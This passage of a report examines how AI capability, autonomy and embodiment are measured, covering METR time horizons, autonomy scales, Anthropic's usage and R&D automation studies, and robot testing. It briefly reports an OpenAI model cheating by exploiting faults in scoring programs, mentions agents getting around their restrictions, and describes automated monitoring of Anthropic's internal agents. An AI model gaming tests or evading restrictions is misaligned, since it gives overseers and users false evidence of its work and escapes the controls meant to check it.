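| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024, January 2026 tasks | 89 days | 17 times |
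| November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The starting date explains part of the spread. On both sets of tasks, growth is faster when measured from 2024, around the time Epoch AI's index also began to rise faster. The choice of tasks explains much of the rest. The January set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, steepening the trend between them. METR attributes the change to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks, which it selected without a strict rule.

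Forecasts depend heavily on which of these rates is used. A model with a 40-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in about 17 months at the fastest rate and about three years at the slowest. The evidence for acceleration since 2024 is fairly good, but the 89-day figure depends on few models and one choice of tasks, and METR calculated it before the correction.

### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

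METR needs some tasks that a model usually passes and some that it usually fails to find where the model's success rate crosses 50%. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that models failed. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which is why the top of its confidence interval is 66 hours. METR's David Rein warned about this result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

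The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the set nearly saturated. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A time horizon has no ceiling like the 100% of an ordinary benchmark, so the fitted curve can cross 50% beyond the longest tasks, where METR has no data, and the resulting estimate may be very large but poorly supported.

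The November update added much longer tasks, which should help. But Faisal reports that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates, so any error in them would directly affect the horizon. Hardly anyone can pay several experts to spend a month each on the same task, and this problem will get worse as models improve.

Cheating adds another source of error. An agent cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the work, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR checks runs for signs of cheating automatically and by hand, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. In June 2026, METR measured the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

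Neither figure measures how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete without cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure ignores the possibility that the model could have done the work properly, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. The lower figure is the better guide for someone who needs the work done, because a user gains nothing from a false pass. A model that cheats may still be planning carefully over many steps, but to get a high score rather than to reach the goal its testers set.

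### Capability at long tasks, not time left alone

METR states on its page that the time horizon is not the length of time an agent can run by itself, though readers often take it that way. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. An agent could also run all night on a ten-minute task and get nowhere.

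The misreading is widespread. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, calls Claude Mythos Preview's result an "autonomy record". METR's own wording has sometimes contributed to the misreading, since its January release describes the method as a way to measure "autonomous capabilities".

METR gives every model much the same freedom in its tests, so the time horizon measures capability at long tasks. People have little reason to leave a system alone with a day's work that it will probably get wrong, so the time horizon is also indirect evidence about autonomy, but it cannot replace records of real use.

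The time horizon is also not a pure measure of agency. Longer tasks tend to have both more steps and harder ones. An agent might fail a six-hour task because it lost track of its plan or because it lacked the knowledge for one step, and METR records the same failure in both cases. Long horizons do require agency, since no system could debug a complex program for hours without choosing and revising its own steps. But a rise in the horizon may come from better planning, more knowledge or a better harness.

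The effect of the harness seems modest in METR's own data. When METR moved its tests to different software in January, it ran five models on the original tasks in both systems. o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, and both changes are well within the uncertainty for each model. But Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent progress probably comes from harnesses and tools such as code interpreters rather than from larger models. If he is right, this changes the explanation of the trend more than the trend itself, because users can have the tools too.

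### Messy work, missing context and reliability

Critics accept that models have improved at METR's tasks but dispute what this implies about other work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too artificial to support conclusions about jobs, and quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A program can score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended problems or judgement. No task involves other agents who might cooperate or compete, and there are few tasks where a limited resource must be used carefully or where mistakes have severe consequences.

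METR tested part of this objection in its original study. It rated its longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a novel situation or real-time coordination. Agents did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. This is a fair reply for the range METR covered, but the average task scored only 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8. METR thought writing a good research paper would score at least 9, so the study provides little evidence about that kind of work. METR's later comparison across domains found similar exponential trends at very different absolute levels.

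The November update included a few tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, according to Faisal, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". There are too few tasks to establish a rate of improvement, but the results support Witkin's claim that automatically scored tasks overstate what models can do on other tasks.

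Missing context can slow the professionals whose times METR uses for comparison. They approach each task as a new employee or freelancer would, while someone who knows the project may need far less time. In METR's own repositories, outside contractors took much longer to resolve issues than the maintainers did. The agents' success rate matched what would be expected from the contractors' times and was lower than expected from the maintainers' times. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that estimates of this gap went as high as a factor of 10. At that ratio, a ten-hour horizon could correspond to one hour of an experienced employee's work.

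METR acknowledges this limitation and advises people to read its two-hour tasks as taking two hours for someone with little or no context. That is reasonable as a definition, but it does not help an employer estimate how much of an experienced engineer's day an agent could take over. Timothy Lee points out that real workplace tasks also depend on other tasks and other people.

Witkin also objects to the human times, calling METR's group of testers very small and biased. METR can answer that they are experienced professionals, but most of them attended highly ranked universities, and METR often has no timings at all for the longest tasks. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, denies that the time people need for a task is a good measure of how hard it is for a machine. GPT-5's mixed results on tasks of similar length suggest that the relation is loose. But the trend requires only that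 success fall on average as human time rises, and it does.

Marcus's main complaint about the headline figure is reliability, since a worker who failed half the time would not keep the job for long. How much this matters depends partly on how easily the results can be checked. If an automatic test can identify a good result, a user can run an agent several times and keep the run that works. With an independent 50% chance each time, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and more attempts would not have helped with those.

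METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. In the worked example, a model with a one-hour horizon had a 99% horizon of 18 seconds. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other. Claude Opus 4.5 was a partial exception, because it set a record at 50% while its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, so progress at 80% has since resumed. There is no comparable evidence at 95% or 99%, so the rate of progress on work that requires near-perfect results is unknown.

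Naam's own objection combines messiness, context and reliability, and is based on tasks that AI companies give their agents internally. He estimates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The exact ratios are doubtful because METR did not measure these longer horizons, and Naam infers them from scores on Epoch AI's index.

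OpenAI's figures nonetheless point the same way. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, states that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Fitting METR's curve to each pair of points gives a rough 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in the later data, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The 80% values are extrapolated well beyond the data, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they assign. If the pattern is real, agents are quickly getting better at long research tasks but becoming reliable at short ones much more slowly.

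## Autonomy: how much people leave to the system

Autonomy can mean what a system could do unsupervised (ability), what its developers and owners allow it to do (permission), or what its users actually leave to it (practice). For example, an agent that can finish a two-hour task alone may still need permission to edit a file.

What a system can do without help, what it is permitted to do, and what it does in practice can all differ at the same time. Suppose a coding agent could repair a company's website and publish the repair without help. The company requires a programmer to approve every publication, so the agent's permission is lower than its ability. But the programmer is busy and approves the repairs without reading them, so in practice nobody checks the work. An agent can also exceed its permission by getting around its restrictions.

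Published definitions differ in the same way. Lassiter and Bent define autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without outside guidance, which is an ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as how far developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement, which is closer to permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats it as a feature of the whole deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the user's supervision and the product's design. Researchers using different definitions could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether agents became more autonomous last year.

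### From driving levels to agent levels

The best-known scale of autonomy is J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted it for AI agents.

| Level | Driving automation (SAE) | AI agents (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything | The system acts only as a person dictates |
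| 1 | One automated function assists the driver | The system does one task; a person directly oversees the rest |
| 2 | Several functions work together; the driver must stay engaged | The system does a range of tasks; a person must be ready to take control |
| 3 | The car drives itself in some conditions; the driver must be ready to take over | The system does most tasks alone but needs a person for critical decisions |
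| 4 | The car drives itself in some conditions with no need for a driver | The system does all tasks alone in some circumstances; a person oversees it in others |
| 5 | The car drives itself in all conditions | The system does all tasks without oversight or control |

The driving scale combines who has to respond when something goes wrong, which changes between Levels 3 and 4, with the range of conditions a car can handle, which changes between Levels 4 and 5. Combining them works fairly well for driving because every car has the same job.

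AI agents do different jobs, so the meaning of a phrase like "most tasks" depends on which tasks one counts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the Go program AlphaGo at Level 3. The program chooses its moves without oversight, but people start and end its games, deal with technical faults and make sure it follows tournament rules. If only the moves counted, AlphaGo could be at Level 5.

Their scale also makes autonomy partly a measure of capability, because a system that learns to do more tasks can move up a level without new permissions from its owner. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) make this objection to scales modelled on driving, which they say often merge what a system can do with what people let it do.

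A higher level of autonomy is not necessarily better. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that developers should not aim for full autonomy unless they have contained the system's effects on the world, limited its capabilities and made sure it is robustly aligned with what people want.

### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues define each level by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer) rather than by counting tasks. To show that the level is a design decision, they take one agent through all five. The agent keeps the same model, the same computer and the same tools for browsing, running code and writing documents. At every level, the user asks it to find out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

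At Level 1 the user is the operator and does the planning, even though the agent may be able to plan the whole project. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers to complete lines of code when the user opens a code editor.

A Level 2 agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. The user leaves the reading to the agent but handles the hypotheses and data analysis, and the two work in parallel. If the agent can't get past a paywall, it tells the user, who tells it to skip the article. The user can take over any part of the work at any time, for example if the agent starts inventing references.

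At Level 3, the agent does the planning and most of the work, and the user acts as a consultant. For example, a user might ask a research agent to leave out the statistics until they have seen its research questions, and the agent then rewrites the plan. The agent also asks which areas of the literature to explore further. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but cannot take over the work or edit the results freely.

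Before a Level 4 agent starts, the user specifies which actions need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent displays its plan but does not ask for comments. It chooses the datasets itself and returns to the user only when it needs a consequential decision or something it cannot supply, such as a password. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to confirm, whereas a Level 3 agent might have asked what kind of report the user wanted.

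At Level 5 the user makes the request and then only observes. The agent searches, changes its plan when it meets obstacles, analyses the data and polishes the report. The user can read a log of its actions but can control the agent only by switching it off.

The model, tools and computer never change, so they cannot determine the level. This is a sound argument about permission. An agent can also have little agency and a great deal of autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe one that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, unsupervised.

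The example assumes a model good enough to write the report alone. Developers could use the Level 5 design with a much weaker model, but few people would want the result.

The levels are also an imperfect guide to risk. Feng and colleagues compare a Level 5 agent that earns money by itself with a Level 4 agent that needs one approval to do the same. The two carry similar risks if the user will readily give that approval. Users who approve out of habit can make a Level 4 agent work almost like a Level 5 one, and Feng and colleagues list preventing such habitual approval as an open problem.

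Under one proposal, an independent body would test agents and issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which each may operate. A developer who changed an agent's tools or working environment would have to renew its certificate. The certificate would cover how the agent behaves towards its user, but it could not guarantee that the user pays attention.

### Capability as a ceiling on permission

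Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil use two separate scales. One grades what a system can do, from C1 to C5. The other grades what an organisation allows it to do, from A1 to A5, and the system's capability limits how high this second grade can be.

| Capability | What the system can do | Highest permission | What people do at that permission level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Recognise patterns or return a result when called | A1 | Carry out the work, using the system for single steps |
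| C2 | Reason and advise | A2 | Make the decisions and take all the actions |
| C3 | Plan and complete tasks that people define | A3 | Supervise, approve actions or keep the means to reverse them |
| C4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | A4 | Set goals and limits, and deal with exceptions |
| C5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring and adapting | A5 | Set policies in advance |

An organisation first assesses the system's capability, which sets the ceiling on its autonomy. It then checks whether the risk is acceptable at a given level of permission, and chooses a lower level if it is not. If the risk is too high even at A1, the organisation should redesign the system instead of deploying it.

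They describe two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It can diagnose a gap and start a repair from a single general instruction, which puts it at C4, but it runs at A3 because an unchecked repair job could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who have to review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but only gives advice, at A2, because its conclusions are hard to check against an outside source and engineers cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

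These cases show that a company can deliberately give a system less autonomy than its ability would allow, and why it might do so. But they come from the company's own staff, and Zheng and colleagues report no data on whether the restrictions prevented errors. The ceiling is also a rule of their framework, not a finding. A scripted factory arm has almost no capability as they define it, yet it can weld all day without anyone approving each weld. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited job, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling.

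### What users let a coding agent do

Anthropic's February 2026 study is one of the larger measurements of how much people leave to agents in practice. It used records from Claude Code, where a turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

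By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and they may give the agent harder tasks.

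The agent also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A developer could presumably train a model to ask more or fewer questions without changing its capabilities.

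Anthropic also asked Claude to classify nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the figures for human involvement are upper limits.

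Anthropic concludes from these results that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". One piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Another is that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

The comparison with METR is weak because a time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, while turn length measures how long the agent runs. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers three and a half hours of human work. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. Turns may also be short just because people asked for small tasks. An overhang probably exists, since users can immediately grant more freedom by changing a setting, but its size cannot be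 determined from these figures.

A more direct measure of autonomy is who makes the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

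Claude took about ten actions per user message on average. It took about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. The study left out sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity, so it probably understates how much people leave to Claude overall.

### Who leads the research at Anthropic

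Anthropic also measures how much of its own research it leaves to AI. Its R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, uses a scale from Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

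Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the earlier figure at 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. Subtracting the 26% that Claude led leaves at least 64% at AL3. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at AL5 would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

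Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. It acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so Claude helped to grade how much of the work it had led. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because a high figure advertises its product and supports its warnings about the pace of AI development. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company mentions the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-made work.

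METR (2026), an outside group, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied on a survey about how people used the company's model. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Work records avoid some of the problems of opinion surveys, but outsiders would need to rate a sample of the same records to check the index. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases.

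The rise from under 1% to 26% is large enough that some of it is probably real, even if the exact figures are unreliable. The index doesn't show whether Claude became able to do more, Anthropic's staff became more willing to hand work over, or both.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, but engineers might have specified every function in that code. The report also distinguishes between fixing a faulty export button on request, investigating why a network slows down, and deciding what a team should build next. An AI system could write all the code for each of these tasks with very different amounts of autonomy.

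Supervision inside Anthropic is largely automated. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor screened every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these reached a person. The agents were under constant supervision with very little human involvement, so counting only human checks would miss most of the controls on them.

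Records of finished work can also leave out help from people. Suppose agents complete 40 out of 100 long research tasks, but a person has to step in on 20 of those 40. The 40% success rate overstates what the agents could do unsupervised, because they completed only 20 tasks alone.

### How independent is autonomy from capability?

An owner can change what a system is permitted to do without changing the model, and how much people leave to the system also varies when the model stays the same. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, a novice's message led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. Much of that gap comes from differences in the work. After the researchers adjusted for the kind of task, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, experts' messages still led to about 41% more actions than novices', a compounded increase of about 9% for each of the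 four steps from novice to expert.

But people also leave more to better models. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the number of times people intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A better model probably explains part of the fall, because it makes fewer mistakes that need correcting. Staff also gained experience with the tool, and the product improved, and these figures don't separate the three effects.

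The link is probably stronger in some kinds of work than in others. Software is easy to test, so a programmer can trust an agent's work without watching it. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, which Anthropic expects could make trust grow more slowly. ExxonMobil's oil-well adviser would probably remain an adviser for some time even with a much better model, because mistakes would still be expensive and irreversible.

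How much freedom people give a system depends on how damaging its errors would be and how easily they can check its work, as well as on its capability. A forecast based on capability alone will probably overestimate autonomy where errors are damaging and hard to detect.

### Measuring autonomy without measuring capability again

A pure measure of autonomy should change when people give the same model more freedom, but not when a better model replaces the old one while permissions, tasks and users' habits stay fixed. Many common measures fail at least one of these conditions.

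Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts tasks alone. If it fails to reach a chosen pass rate, a person gives it more help each round until it does, and the amount of help determines its autonomy level. This is a useful way to measure how much help an agent needs, but if two agents have the same design, the more capable one will tend to need less help and receive a higher level. The method therefore contradicts their argument that developers can set autonomy separately from capability.

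In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues instead inspect the code that runs an agent and score it for the agent's possible impact and for human oversight. This is cheaper and safer than running the agent on test tasks. Inspecting the code can show that a payment requires approval, but not whether anyone reads the request before approving it.

| Measure | Would a better model alone change it? | Would more freedom alone change it? |
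|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Yes | Not under METR's fixed test conditions |
| Length of a turn | Yes, in either direction | Yes |
| Human interventions per session | Yes, because fewer errors need correcting | Yes |
| Help needed in an assisted evaluation | Yes | Only if the agent's design changes |
| Score from inspecting the code | No | Yes, if the change is in the code |
| Share of sessions with automatic approval | No, if users keep their settings | Yes |
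| Share of decisions that people make | Perhaps, if the new model asks fewer questions | Yes |

Turn length is particularly misleading, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and can seem less autonomous. Interruption counts also need careful interpretation, because people interrupt for different reasons. In Anthropic's February study, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrected the agent, but in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements.

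Automatic approval and the share of decisions come closest to measuring autonomy, but neither is enough alone. A user who has switched on automatic approval may still be watching every step. It would help to know what share of an agent's consequential actions a person examines before they take effect, and how quickly someone could stop or reverse the rest. Researchers should report these figures alongside task difficulty and success rate, without combining them. Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) similarly rates the autonomy people give Claude separately from the task's complexity and how well Claude does it.

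A company could run an experiment to separate the effect of a better model from the effect of habit. It would randomly give some users a new model and others the old one, with the same default permissions, and record how often each group turns on automatic approval. Any difference between the groups would show how much extra freedom people grant because the model is better.

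## Embodiment: acting through a physical body

A coding agent with every permission a company can give it still cannot pick up a cup, because it lacks embodiment, meaning sensors and moving parts of its own. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, an embodied system has to do more than handle text and images. It has to perceive its surroundings, reason about how objects behave, and act on its judgements through a body.

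Every embodied system has physical reach, but a system without a body can also have reach by working through people or existing machines. When it is unclear whose body is acting, it helps to ask who or what uses sensing to guide the movement. Someone pouring water into a glass, for example, watches the level and slows down as it rises. An embodied system makes such adjustments itself, using what it senses after each movement to choose the next one, while a system that only sends instructions leaves them to a person or another machine.

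### Four test cases

A teleoperated humanoid is embodied, but its operator supplies most of the skill. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event. According to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), it is fairly clear that people were controlling them remotely. If so, the event provided good evidence about Tesla's hardware but almost none about its software.

According to Market Business News, 1X's $20,000 household humanoid, NEO, will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores. A success rate for such a robot means little unless readers know which chores involved a remote expert.

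A robot vacuum is fully embodied, since it senses walls and furniture and steers its own wheels. It also works with little human involvement. But it can only clean floors, so having a body doesn't make a system general.

A driverless car is a robot, although few people call it one. It senses the road with cameras and other instruments and acts through its steering, brakes and wheels. It can carry a passenger across a city but cannot load their suitcase.

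The last case is a chatbot that sends orders to an automated laboratory. The laboratory's machines measure, mix and heat the samples, and the chatbot gets the results back as text. The chatbot has considerable physical reach but no embodiment. If engineers instead gave it live camera images and let it correct a robot arm during each movement, the chatbot, camera and arm would form an embodied system. Other arrangements fall in between. Anthropic, for example, has tested language models as supervisors of a separate policy that moves the arm.

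A robot's skill depends on both its hardware and its algorithm, just as an agent's benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness. The roboticist Chris Paxton writes in *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* (It Can Think) that hardware factors such as sensor placement, motor type and heat build-up often matter more to a task than the algorithm does.

### Moving, handling, transfer and endurance

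Physical skill has several parts, and a robot can be excellent at one and poor at the others. Moving around tolerates the most error. *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), points out that a robot can safely be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Moving around also involves fewer of the contact forces that simulators reproduce badly, so engineers can do much of the training in simulation. For example, the humanoid maker Figure reports in *Introducing Helix 02* that one layer of its robot's control system learned entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments, and then worked on real robots.

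Handling objects is harder for robots than dancing because objects react to being touched, and a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all react differently. When a robot dances, one robot company's chief executive told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything". People therefore easily misjudge what robots can do. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says that robots can perform acrobatics that few humans could manage, yet have great difficulty picking up a Coke can.

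Transfer means success on objects, places or tasks that did not appear in the robot's training. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls this the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. Transfer is a matter of degree. The head of the startup Generalist told Understanding AI that his company had basically solved changes of background. But a robot trained to put a lunchbox into a backpack that zips might still fail with one that buckles. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, a Galbot robot needed about five minutes of training for each new product. Generalist and another startup, Skild AI, both announced in August 2026 that their latest models could learn a new task from a single demonstration. If independent tests confirm this, new tasks would be much easier to teach.

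Endurance is how long a robot keeps working before it overheats, runs down its battery or breaks. Rivière and Denain put the limit at about two hours for the best four-legged robots and 10 to 20 hours for wheeled ones. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, is also limited by heat. An industry analyst said in July 2026 that it could work for five to 15 minutes before a ten-minute rest. Some faults take too long to appear in a short demonstration. Agility Robotics found that a circuit board in its humanoids' legs flexed over thousands of steps, until a leg failed whenever the robot crouched.

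Figure's longest factory trial gives better evidence of endurance. Its Figure 02 humanoid worked for about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025 and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts, or about 72 an hour. BMW installed extra safety barriers and partitions for the trial.

Working for many hours is different from completing a long task. The robot at BMW repeated one short operation, whereas assembling a kitchen cabinet requires many different steps and therefore agency. According to Understanding AI, Physical Intelligence's most recent model could remember its actions for at most 15 minutes. The roboticist Benjie Holson, who publishes challenges for robots, labels two of his tasks "long horizon", and neither takes a person more than five minutes.

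### Why robots are hard to test

Unlike a language model, a robot cannot be tested with a fixed list of questions, because each movement changes what it senses next. Small errors accumulate, and a good policy has to recover from them. Paxton argues that a recorded dataset cannot show whether a policy would recover, which leaves testers with real trials or simulation.

Trials on real robots are slow because a person has to put the robot and the objects back in place after nearly every attempt, and robots overheat or break down. Understanding Robots, another newsletter, reports that the startup Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots when it tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. If Pantograph divided the trials evenly, each model had 80. A success rate near 50% would then have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so the test could easily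 miss a modest difference between the models.

The cost also limits how many tasks testers can include. The independent evaluator Robocurve uses six, and the real-world part of RoboDojo, an academic benchmark, has 18. With so few tasks, adding or removing one or two can change which robot comes first.

Simulation avoids the manual resets but introduces errors. Somebody has to specify the friction, mass and contact behaviour of every object, and a policy that works with those values may fail on a real machine. Roboticists call this the sim-to-real gap. Simulations can also get people's behaviour wrong. Fetch Robotics tested its warehouse robots in a simulation where workers always walked to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, and this small difference greatly affected how well the company's algorithms performed. In another case, a walking robot from Fauna Robotics could handle almost every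 surface but had trouble on an unusually rough carpet.

A good result may also reflect heavy practice on one task. In September 2025 Holson published 15 tasks that he believed would challenge the best robots, including opening doors and peeling an orange. Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within three and a half months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson explains that a person teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings. For turning a sock inside out, the company used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data.

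The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. Holson had expected some of the tasks to require force sensing, but the robots managed with cameras alone, which was a real advance. The result is little evidence of how robots would do on tasks for which nobody has recorded hundreds of examples. Holson set harder challenges in January 2026, such as hammering a nail. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them.

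Companies can also choose the benchmarks on which their robots do best, and some teams try to game the rankings. RoboArena relies on volunteers to compare pairs of policies, but It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered and then often left their assigned evaluations unfinished.

Outsiders have barely tested the leading American models. According to Understanding Robots, most American entries on public leaderboards come from organisations such as Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI, which have their own reasons to release models openly. The main exception is π0.5, which Physical Intelligence released in 2025. The public has seen little of the newest models from Generalist, Dyna and Skild AI beyond videos and blog posts.

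The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes a typical case, in which Figure's humanoid unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes. The company gave no error rates and did not say how many attempts it had filmed. A video like this proves that the robot did the job once. Paxton thinks the major companies have too much to lose to compete in open tests.

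### What robots could do in early 2026

Robots have no equivalent of Epoch AI's capability index or METR's time horizon, so Rivière and Denain judged them task by task. They chose 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation, and looked for the robot of any shape that did each task best. They considered only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots now in use, which follow scripts or remote operators.

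They placed each task at one of five stages. At the "early research" stage, robots have performed only fragments of the task. At "significant limits in lab", robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints. A task is "validated in lab" when most of the skills work reliably enough in controlled settings for companies to consider using them. "Pilot deployment" is real use within a small area or a narrow role, and "production deployment" is commercial use with proven economic value.

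| Task | Stage, February 2026 | Reported success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production | Over 99% | Close to human |
| Inspecting underwater | Production | No published rate | – |
| Delivering food | Pilot | High, by practitioners' accounts | About 7 km/h on wheels |
| Carrying a person through a building | Pilot | Not measured directly | Walking pace or slower |
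| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | Validated in lab | 95% | 4 times slower than a person |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | 5 times slower for towels, at least 10 for jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails on the first try | Slow |
| Connecting cables inside a PC case | Significant limits | 100% for four rigid connectors in the open | 27 seconds per connector |
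| Inserting small objects, such as keys | Significant limits | 83% for threading shoelaces | 3 to 5 times slower |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | No robot does every part | Dishwasher loading about 40% slower |
| Taking out the rubbish | Significant limits | Parts of the task only | About 10 times slower |
| Watering plants | Significant limits | Spills, and pours on leaves | Within 2 times human |
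| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | Fragments only | – |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Fragments only | Sandwich 2.5 times slower |

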